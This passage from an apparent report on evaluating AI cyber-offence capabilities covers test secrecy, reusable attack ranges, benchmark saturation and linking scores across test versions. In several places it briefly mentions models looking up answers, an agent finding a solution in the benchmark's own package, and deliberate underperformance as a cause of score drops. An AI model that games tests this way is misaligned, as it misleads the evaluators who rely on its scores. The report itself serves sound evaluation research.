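### Defences and what they cost

Keeping tasks private is the most direct defence against memorised solutions and online lookup, but it doesn't stop developers from training on similar tasks. The secrecy is also rarely complete, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the tasks there.

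The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes, which public tests often contain. When Lee and colleagues prepared the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, they found faults in 26, such as missing files and faulty set-ups. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, didn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, and reported this to the maintainer. Private tests presumably contain similar mistakes, and fewer people can notice them. OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench has this problem, because readers can't interpret the 39% without knowing which of its 20 vulnerabilities are exploitable.

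Evaluators can allow some checking without publishing everything. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. If scores later rise faster on the public subset than on the hidden tasks, exposure is probably having an effect. This works for a battery, but an evaluator with only one or two scenarios has too few to split.

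Outside review can also help. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on its own Claude models and gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. An evaluator with a private test could give an independent reviewer similar access. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The reviewer could then confirm that two models took the same test, though not that the test was good.

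Marker strings are an easier way to protect public tests. Test creators put a unique piece of text in every file so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. Evaluators can also check whether a model can reproduce the string, which would show that it was trained on some of the files. But the method depends on developers' cooperation, and a solution that someone else posts on a blog won't contain the marker. ExploitBench's public results come with a request not to train on the held-out tasks or transcripts and then present the model as independently tested, which also relies on trust.

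Running a test offline stops a model from looking up published answers, but it can still recall answers it learned in training. Offline testing can also make a model look weaker than it would be in a real attack. During cyber tests, CAISI saw agents use the internet legitimately to read documentation and install software. It now runs coding tests fully offline but lets cyber agents install packages and visit selected websites. Even this limited access needs care, because in one of Lee and colleagues' runs the agent found the answer in the benchmark's own software package.

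Transcript review can catch lookups that get past these restrictions. CAISI found that its AI reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution to each task, and it recommends that test creators supply solutions in a standard format, perhaps only on request. AI reviewers still miss cases, and human checking takes time. AISI says this work delays its results and that, in the worst case, the results can be invalid. Shortcuts significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. Review is also less useful against memorised solutions, because a model can reproduce one without mentioning that it has seen it before, although Astra did write that it recognised a vulnerability.

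Evaluators can also delay publication until they have finished using a test. Outsiders can then examine the tasks and check the old results, but by then companies and governments may have acted on those results. Live competitions shorten the wait, because the challenges are new when the models attempt them and usually become public soon afterwards. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online competitions in the first eight months of 2025, so fresh tasks are plentiful. However, next year's models will face different challenges, so evaluators will have to link the two sets of scores to compare those models with this year's.

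## Building scenarios that can be used more than once

When an end-to-end scenario leaks, the evaluator needs another one ready. Live competitions supply fresh CTFs but rarely whole company networks, so evaluators usually write the scenario as a template from which a program can build many variants.

### What a reusable scenario needs

The evaluator describes the whole environment in code, including the machines, software versions, network links and planted files. A program then rebuilds it for each run, so nothing one model changed or broke affects the next. *AgentCyberRange*, for example, starts each target afresh in containers, waits until it is ready, and removes it after the attempt. The ranges in Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also run in containers.

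Scoring has to be automatic too, or graders' standards will drift from one model to the next. In *AgentCyberRange*, a model shows that it controls a machine by writing a file with a set name on that machine. Ordinary access is enough for some machines, while others require the file to be in the administrator's folder. A checker looks for these files at intervals. A model that takes over a machine but leaves no file gets no credit, so the score depends slightly on following instructions.

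Each variant also needs a proven solution, because a network can start up correctly and still be impossible to attack. Jiang and colleagues examined 200 automatically composed ranges. The machines and services worked in 190 of them, but the validating agent completed the attack in only 120. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) provides 226 scenarios with the specifications and random seeds needed to rebuild them. All 226 passed the deployment checks. But 457 of their 867 steps rely on software vulnerabilities, and for those steps the checks confirm that the vulnerable service is running but do not carry out the attack.

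A template can vary the network layout, the attack path, or surface details such as names and passwords. An algorithm generated the layouts of 30 of the 40 test networks in *Incalmo* (2025). Jiang and colleagues' system changes the path by swapping vulnerabilities, after checking that each break-in gives the attacker what the next one requires. For instance, if a flaw only lets the attacker read files, the next exploit can't be one that requires running commands.

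An evaluator can publish a few variants as examples and keep the rest private. DSIT, the UK government department responsible for AISI, commissioned ranges from the company Hack The Box (DSIT, 2025). It required a solution for every task and told the supplier not to try the tasks on any model that keeps logs. Publishing the template makes private variants less protected, because a developer can then generate similar ones and train on them.

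### When only the surface changes

Variants that share a solution may still differ in difficulty. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) measured this on 16 CTFs written in Python. They rewrote each one in 23 ways without changing its behavior, and confirmed that the original solution still worked. Thirteen model configurations attempted every version five times.

| Change to the code | Success rate |
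|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| All names replaced | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with names replaced | 55.7% |
| Code scrambled by an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

New names barely affected the models' performance, which suggests that the models weren't relying on recognising familiar ones. The larger drops are poor evidence of memorisation, because the rewritten code is also harder to read. Models made about twice as many tool calls on the combined rewrite as on the original, and across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from hitting the 200,000-token limit. A larger budget would probably close some of the gap between versions, so a finding that two variants are equally hard applies only to the token budget used in the test.

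Renaming can also break the scoring. *ALIAS* (2026) renamed parts of tasks in which models write formal specifications of software. Scores fell, in large part because the grader required specific names that the model had never been given. A range could have the same fault if a variant renamed a target file but the instructions didn't include the new name. *AgentCyberRange* avoids this by giving the model the exact location of each marker file.

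### A variant that is 10 points easier

Suppose an older model finishes variant A of a scenario in 40% of runs. A walkthrough then appears online, and the evaluator switches to variant B, which has the same attack path but new names and fewer irrelevant machines. Unknown to the evaluator, B is 10 points easier for every model. The evaluator compares the newer model's score on B with the older model's 40% on A:

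| Newer model on A (never measured) | Newer model on B | Apparent change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | none | 10 points worse |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points better | none |
| 50% | 60% | 20 points better | 10 points better |

An effect too small to notice in any single task can produce a difference of this size. Replacing names lowered success on the CTFs by 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error. But a model that passed each step of the earlier 32-step chain 98.0% of the time would finish 52% of attacks, while one that passed each step 97.3% of the time would finish 42%. Retries would narrow this gap. On a battery made of the same tasks, the score would fall by less than a point.

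Jiang and colleagues' results contain a real case. Across the four network sizes they used for each attack chain, only the background machines changed. The smallest and largest networks gave these success rates:

| Model | About 7 visible machines | About 50 visible machines |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% |

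GLM-5.2 beats DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about five points on both small and large networks. An evaluator who tested GLM-5.2 on the large networks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the small ones would conclude that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five points better.

The remedy is to calibrate by running the same models on both variants before one replaces the other. All four models here lost about 10 points, so a correction based on any one of them would have worked for the rest. But each figure is an average over 287 attack chains, and a single pair of variants could affect models very differently. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether models can install software on compromised machines and keep their access. On its 65 multi-machine tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19 and GLM-5.2 completed 18, but their success rates differed markedly from one network layout to another. A new variant with a different layout could favour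 either model. The evaluator therefore needs to calibrate with several models, preferably of different strengths and from different developers.

When models succeed about half the time, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate between two variants with 80% reliability takes about 390 runs of each variant, or roughly 100 per variant for each of four models. AISI puts a run on a long range at about $85, so testing one replacement would cost about $66,000. Comparing step counts instead might reduce the number of runs somewhat, and shorter ranges are much cheaper.

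Testing each model on several variants of a scenario is usually better than relying on one. If variants differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 10 points, giving an older and a newer model one randomly chosen variant each adds an error of about 14 points to the comparison. Giving each model 20 random variants cuts this to about 3 points. If both models take the same 20, most of the error cancels, but the evaluator then needs access to the older model.

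The difficulty of a pool of variants can still drift when the evaluator adds to it. Jiang and colleagues kept only ranges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete when it had instructions for each break-in. When they gave 150 of the rejected ranges to the stronger Kimi-K3, it completed 12. If a stronger model validates next year's additions, they will include harder attacks, and new models will seem to have improved less than they have. The evaluator should therefore keep the validating model fixed or calibrate each batch.

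### AgentCyberRange and what its openness allows

*AgentCyberRange* is the most complete open set of this kind so far. One part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 18 were previously unknown, 56 were public, and its creators inserted the other 36. The other part has eight company-like networks with 156 machines, of which 43 lie on an attack path and the rest are decoys. Some networks restart machines to test whether the attacker can keep access, and some include antivirus software or an AI agent that defends the network.

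Its creators tested six models in June 2026, each with its developer's coding agent where one existed. The figures below are averages over three runs. The last column shows results when the model also received the network layout and details of the weaknesses.

| Model | Web applications | Networks, no hints | Networks, detailed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
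| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.5 is well ahead on the networks but only slightly ahead on the web applications. The order of the next four models on the networks means little, because less than four percentage points separate Claude Opus 4.7 from GLM-5.1. That is about one and a half targets, given the roughly 41 scored targets that the published percentages imply.

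The test conditions also weren't quite equal. Each run had a two-hour limit, and GLM-5.1's runs on the networks averaged 111 minutes, compared with 85 for GPT-5.5. Many of GLM-5.1's runs probably hit the limit, perhaps partly because of slow servers. *AgentCyberRange* also excludes 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, while Jiang and colleagues count refusals as failures. Either rule is defensible, but a model that often refuses will look stronger on *AgentCyberRange*.

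Anyone can now rerun these ranges on a newer model, and the creators list the exact version of every coding agent they used. But models can install extra tools from the internet during a run, so a later model may get newer ones. The defending agent also needs to stay the same, because a better defender makes the range harder. The networks and web applications are public, so future models may train on them.

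### What ranges cost to build

Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, built *AgentCyberRange*, though its creators don't say how long it took. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes networks of several machines as relatively costly to build and maintain. Other sources give some figures:

| Work | Stated cost or time |
|---|---|
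| AISI's Zero Energy | Five months to design, build and secure |
| DSIT's infrastructure ranges | £590,500 over six months |
| DSIT's tests of individual skills | £545,000 over ten months |
| Jiang and colleagues' generated ranges | 16 minutes to deploy and first test each candidate |

A separate notice by DSIT (2025) describes the contract for individual skills, which covers CTFs. Neither notice gives the number of items delivered, so the two sums don't show how much more a range costs than a CTF. The range contract also paid for automated graders and human baselines, which a cheaper range might lack.

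The 16 minutes exclude the earlier work of turning 239 vulnerabilities into reusable parts. Since about 62% of candidates passed, each accepted range took about 26 minutes of deployment and testing. At that rate, a pool of hundreds of variants is practical. Hand-built ranges can have a coherent story, but Ghanem points out that generated ones tend to lack this. For example, they may not include a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is organised.

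In one hand-built path in *AgentCyberRange*, the attacker has to break into a company wiki, find login details there for a code repository, and read the code to discover a flaw in another application. None of the six models completed it. They got into the wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords and internal information. A chain of unrelated vulnerabilities wouldn't have exposed that weakness. Experts could write a few coherent stories and let a program vary the names, layout and background machines, though each story would still need its own calibration.

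### FrontierCyber and tests that get used up

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on real phones, databases, browsers and other products. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and doesn't tell the model where to look. It fixes the starting position, tools, budget and objective, which might be to read a protected file. A hidden value in the system confirms success. Partial progress can also leave evidence. On one phone, Irregular installed an app with a unique name that the browser had no legitimate way to learn. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions.

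Such a test is more realistic than a simulated network but harder to reuse. When a model finds a new flaw, Irregular reports it to the manufacturer, and the patched product no longer contains it. Irregular can keep the old version, but the challenge then tests whether a later model can exploit a known weakness. Better models use up more challenges because they find more flaws.

Irregular therefore compares models only when they are run at the same time on the same snapshot, a dated record of every challenge and software version. It doesn't compare a June run with a September run, even on one snapshot, because someone may have published a relevant flaw in between. To extend the series, it has to rerun an older model alongside each new one. Comparing scores from successive snapshots would probably understate progress, since patches remove the flaws that models have shown they can find.

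No one knows in advance how hard these challenges are, so Irregular predicts it from features such as the complexity of the software and how thoroughly experts have already examined it. Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same snapshot, and also ran its other two suites:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
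| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, solved at least once | – | 20 of 22 |

The predicted difficulty levels did not match these two models' results well. Sol solved a slightly larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. An evaluator therefore couldn't safely replace one Medium challenge with another just because they share a label. But the comparison between the models doesn't depend on the labels, because both models faced the same challenges. Their overall gap of 23 points is more than five standard errors, even without the extra precision of a paired comparison.

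Astra also improved substantially on the multi-step scenarios, gaining 32 points. There are only ten scenarios, but if the gain varied between them with a standard deviation of 30 points, a gain of about 21 points would be statistically significant. On the Atomic Challenges, the short tasks mentioned earlier, Sol was already near the ceiling on two of the three skills, and Astra barely improved on the third, evasion. The same change of model can therefore look large or small depending on which suite an evaluator runs, partly because of ceilings and partly because some skills improved more than others.

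Irregular carried out this work with OpenAI and doesn't say who paid for it. Irregular's earlier post, *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that use its tests, so this is not a fully independent comparison. The post also reported that no model had solved any scenario in Irregular's new suite, probably the one it later named CyScenarioBench. Astra has now solved nine of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios at least once.

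## How component batteries reach their ceiling

A component battery stops distinguishing between the strongest models some time before they reach full marks. How soon this happens depends on how many tasks those models still fail and how many of the failed tasks are faulty.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnated if the scores cluster well below that level, because better models' scores may still spread out.

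Their index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce. For a score *s* on *n* tasks, the steps are:

SE(*s*) = √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*^0.5]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/√[SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²]

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The usual standard error formula divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* instead, because the tests in their sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise seem able to separate almost any two models. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

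Suppose the best model scores 96% on a 40-task battery and the fifth-best scores 89%. The standard errors of the two scores are then 7.8 and 12.4 points, and the standard error of the gap between them is 14.7 points. *R*, the gap divided by its standard error, is 7/14.7, or 0.48, and the index is about 0.80.

That label depends heavily on using the square root. Dividing by *n* would give the same scores an index of 0.24, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label, although their order hardly changed. The index is therefore better for ranking tests by saturation than for deciding whether a particular test is saturated.

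The index also doesn't distinguish a ceiling from a plateau, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. If the best model scored 30% on those 40 tasks and the fifth-best scored 23%, the index would be 0.92, even though a stronger model could still score up to 70 percentage points higher.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when Akhtar and colleagues modelled all the benchmarks' properties together, age and number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for number of tasks comes partly from the index's formula. If a benchmark with scores of 96% and 89% had 1,500 tasks instead of 40, its index would fall from 0.80 to 0.25. Larger tests are more precise, but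 the result doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

Keeping test data private showed no reliable effect on saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study had little chance of detecting one. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, the difference would not have been significant (*p* of about 0.11). There is also little reason to expect private test data to prevent saturation when models are genuinely improving. Privacy helps keep high scores meaningful, which matters more for dangerous capabilities than for most of the benchmarks in this sample. The sample consisted of general text benchmarks, covering areas such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge, so the saturation rates may not carry over to cyber or biology.

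### When too few failures are left

If two models attempt the same battery, only the tasks on which their results differ can show which is better. Suppose an older model fails five tasks and a newer one solves every task. If the two were equally good, each of those five tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16. That is too often to meet the conventional standard for statistical significance, which is one in 20. With six tasks, the chance falls to one in 32, which meets it.

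So if each task is simply solved or failed, a battery can't show a significant improvement over a model that fails fewer than six of its tasks. A 40-task battery reaches that point when the older model scores 87.5%, a 70-task battery at 93% and a 1,507-task battery at 99.7%. (This exact calculation is slightly stricter than the approximate formula used earlier, which becomes unreliable when so few tasks differ.)

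Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the same process in a simple model. They write a task's power to separate models as

φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

Here φ is a curve that peaks when the task's difficulty matches the ability of the strongest models. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the task has become, for example because its solution has leaked. As models improve, only the hardest tasks still provide useful information.

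Esposito and Zhang add that replacing those tasks becomes steadily more expensive because few experts can write them. They assume this in the model. Their supporting evidence is pay data from one labour platform, which shows that such expertise is scarce but not that writing harder tasks always requires scarcer experts.

### Cybench and CyberGym

Cybench, a public cyber battery, has 40 capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). *CyberGym* (2025) introduces a much larger public battery, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each vulnerability, the model receives a description and the source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The best systems succeeded on about 20% when the test came out in June 2025.

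The online summaries *Cybench* and *CyberGym* give these average scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% |

Anthropic considers Cybench saturated. It ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits, and Opus 4.5's failures amounted to about four tasks. Even a perfect score by a successor would therefore be an improvement of only about four tasks.

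The two models that tie on Cybench differ by 16 points on CyberGym, about ten standard errors if the tasks are independent. Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would reduce the gap to nine points, but that would still be a clear difference on a test this large.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 system card, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The conclusion was right for Cybench but premature for CyberGym, on which the next model scored much higher.

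Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring were close to their ceilings, and Epoch AI thinks this helped make the two look equally capable. Some comparisons also used an earlier, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploit development was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it.

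Harder tests soon appeared. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while no other model achieved it on any of them with the standard scaffold. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits on 898 vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 produced 120. But GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench later the same year.

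### Ceilings below 100%

A perfect model may be unable to score 100%, because some tasks reject correct answers or have no solution. Many CyberGym tasks reject correct answers. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed version. This test is easy to run, but it doesn't establish which flaw caused the crash.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks. An AI model reviewed each one twice, and experts settled the disagreements. They found inconsistencies in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. They also examined a full run by GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI:

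| Audit result | Tasks | GLM-5.3's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90% |
| "Fixed" version still contains a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 72% |
| Description and patch concern a different flaw | 110 | 64% |
| Only the description or only the patch is wrong | 23 | 74% |

In one task, the developers of the image software rawspeed had added a missing check to one branch of the code but not to a similar one. GLM-5.3's input crashed the vulnerable version in the right place, but it also crashed the fixed version, apparently through the branch without the check, so the answer failed. Ding and Wu judged that 20 of the model's failed answers had triggered the intended flaw.

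Scoring errors in the model's favour were more common. In 89 of its 1,286 passes, the model seems to have triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and in another 10 there was too little evidence to tell. Counting only confirmed passes lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. This corrected score is an estimate, because an AI reviewer made most of these judgements and they still need independent validation.

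Without the inconsistencies, GLM-5.3 would have scored about 90% overall, roughly five points more than it did, assuming the affected tasks were otherwise as easy as the rest. Epoch AI, using a different method, found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague and treated 95% as the highest possible score. It suspects that the true maximum is lower and that CyberGym is essentially saturated. The security company depthfirst, in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, reports faults like those in the audit and describes a "noisy practical ceiling".

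Such faults matter most when scores are high. GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% and Mythos Preview 83%, but a stricter scoring rule changes GLM-5.3's score by more than six points, so their ranking means little.

A hidden ceiling also makes progress look smaller. Suppose 10% of a battery's tasks are impossible, and two models solve 90% and 95% of the rest. They score 81% and 85.5% overall. The better model fails half as many of the solvable tasks, but its overall failure rate is only about a quarter lower, at 14.5% instead of 19%.

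ExploitGym has a low ceiling for a different reason. Only an estimated 60–70% of its vulnerabilities can be turned into exploits that run unauthorised code, so Epoch AI sets the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, which is 17% of the total and 27% of those estimated to be achievable.

The exact ceiling hardly matters at that level. But if a future model scores 60%, it may have solved every solvable task, or it may still be failing one in seven of them. Evaluators can set a minimum for the ceiling by counting the tasks that at least one model has solved. To find the exact ceiling, they would also have to determine which of the remaining tasks can be solved.

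Scoring rules also affect ExploitGym results. The benchmark counts an exploit only if an AI judge agrees that the model used the assigned vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues report that without this condition, Mythos Preview's total rises from 157 to 226 and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 36. Removing the condition therefore reduces the newer model's lead from about tenfold to about sixfold.

Evaluators can make ExploitGym harder by switching on standard defences for each task, which Wang and colleagues left off in the main comparison. This substantially reduces success rates, so the same vulnerabilities can stay useful for longer without experts having to write new ones. It may also lower the highest achievable score, since the defences may make some flaws impossible to exploit.

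### Turning pass rates into a time horizon

A battery can also run out of long tasks. AISI uses its narrow cyber suite to estimate time horizons, which requires knowing how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Evaluators can fit a falling, S-shaped curve to that pattern. One common form is

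chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human completion time, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

AISI concentrates on the 80% horizon, which it estimated at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. It calculates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

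In February 2026, AISI revised its doubling time for horizons from eight months to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any one model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the faster pace. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't determine how much better, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Under the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

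A fitted curve can't show where success begins to fall unless the model fails some tasks. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, horizons of 15 hours and 150 hours may fit the results about equally well, so the error range extends far upward. Six tasks are also weak evidence about long tasks in general. At the usual 95% confidence level, six successes on six tasks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, and repeating the same tasks adds little evidence. AISI therefore left open whether the two models belonged to a new, faster trend.

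Models reached the suite's ceiling much sooner than the trend predicted. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or 26 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison exaggerates the pace somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, and solving six long tasks doesn't establish an 80% horizon of 12 hours. Still, an evaluator who had used the trend to decide when to write longer tasks would have written them far too late.

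A short task can still be difficult. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved only 73% of its expert-level tasks, even with 50 million tokens per attempt. The horizon results may come from the newer, stronger checkpoint, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If both hold for the same checkpoint, the failures were on tasks that take experts less than eight hours. In that case, the suite's tasks were too short to measure the model's time horizon but hard enough to show whether a later model was better.

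### What the token cap preserves and hides

AISI's token limit keeps horizons measurable by making the tasks harder, but the battery now also measures whether a model can solve a task within the limit. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the remaining long task on every attempt, so the limit had been holding it back.

AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so the cap holds them back more and makes progress look slower. A handicap that affected all models equally would leave the trend unchanged. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour at any token budget. A year later, its successor reaches four hours with the cap and eight without it. The capped results give a doubling time of six months, and the uncapped results give four months.

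AISI's capped series probably understates how fast abilities are growing for attackers with large budgets, so readers can treat it as a cautious estimate of the pace. The cap seems to matter less when AISI is only identifying which models are similar. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI matched each open model to the same closed models when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks.

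AISI can reasonably keep its cap of 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, provided it also publishes results at higher budgets. The capped results alone are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at that limit.

An evaluator who records how many tokens each successful attempt used can also lower the token cap without rerunning anything, once the tasks become too easy under the current one. A success that took 1.8 million tokens counts under a cap of 2 million but not under a cap of 1 million. This works only if the model didn't know its limit, since it might have worked differently under a lower one. Each reduction would extend the series a little, but the scores would depend more on token efficiency and less on skill.

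### Whether only batteries saturate

Much of the criticism of saturated tests concerns isolated tasks. Axios describes evaluators moving from staged challenges to longer, more realistic attacks. These give better evidence of what a model could do in a real network, but they can saturate too, as models have also solved cyber ranges within months. Axios also cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests designed to stay hard for years now reach their ceiling within months, which fits both isolated tasks and cyber ranges.

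Changing the format alone doesn't seem to delay saturation in general benchmarks either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with fixed answers, such as multiple choice, and tests with free-form answers. Expert-curated benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age, although Akhtar and colleagues couldn't fully rule out age as the explanation.

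In a battery with a good spread of difficulty, models master the easy tasks first, and the evaluator can see how many hard ones remain. This leaves time to add harder tasks while the existing ones still distinguish between models. By contrast, a single range can go from unsolved to reliably solved between two releases, as Zero Energy did, and the evaluator then has no harder part of it left to test models on.

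### Uses for a saturated battery

A battery at its ceiling is still useful for some purposes. A model that solves every task has the skills those tasks require, unless it has memorized the solutions. That may be enough to decide on safeguards, since that decision depends on whether the model can do something dangerous, not on whether another model does it slightly better.

A battery near its ceiling can also place weaker models. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels of its narrow suite. The suite was already hard to use for measuring the horizons of stronger closed models, but this didn't affect a comparison lower on the scale. This stops working when open models reach the ceiling too. If closed models released between February and June all have full marks, and an open model matches them in December,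 the open model is at most ten months behind, and the battery can't narrow that down further.

An unexpected drop in score is informative too. When a model that should score 100% scores 80%, the likely causes are a problem with the tools, refusals, or deliberate underperformance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI overcame the refusals by repeating the attempts. An evaluator who missed them would have underestimated the model's skill.

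Even on tasks that two models always solve, they may differ in what a solution costs. AISI compared costs on such tasks, at the developers' advertised prices:

| Models compared | Closed model, cost per task | Open model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The success rates in each pair were identical, but Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro. That difference matters for estimating how many attacks someone could afford to run. But prices can change even if the model doesn't, so an evaluator tracking efficiency over several years should record tokens used as well as cost.

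## Keeping a trend line when the test changes

When models score near the maximum on a battery or a range leaks, the evaluator has to change the test and can't simply add the new scores to the old series. Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades, because exams need fresh questions and governments still want to know whether pupils are improving.

### Two ways to link tests

Linking puts scores from different tests on one scale. The simplest way is to give both tests to the same candidates, so any difference in their scores comes from the tests. The alternative is to include some of the same questions, called anchor tasks, in both tests. A different group of candidates can then take each test, and their results on the anchor tasks show which group is more able.

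Suppose an evaluator replaces most of a battery but keeps 20 anchor tasks:

| | Anchor tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old version | 12 of 20 (60%) | 60% |
| New model, new version | 15 of 20 (75%) | 50% |

The new model scores lower on the replacement tasks than the old model did on the tasks they replaced, but it does better on the anchors, so the replacements must be harder. Its odds of success on the anchors are 3 to 1, twice the old model's 1.5 to 1. If it has the same advantage on the replacements, where its odds are even (50%), the old model's odds there would be 1 to 2 (about 33%). The real change would then be from about 33% to 50%.

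That estimate depends on three anchor tasks. Even if the new model solved every task the old one solved plus three more, chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.25), so a usable link needs many more anchors.

Anchors work much better in batteries than in ranges. If an evaluator moves five machines from an old range into a new one, a model has to get through the new part of the network before it can attack them, so its success on them depends on steps that earlier models never faced. To link two ranges, the evaluator generally has to run the same models on both.

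Rerunning tests is easier with models than with people, because a saved checkpoint's abilities don't change. A school can't use this year's test to measure what last year's ten-year-olds could do a year ago, because they have since had another year of lessons.

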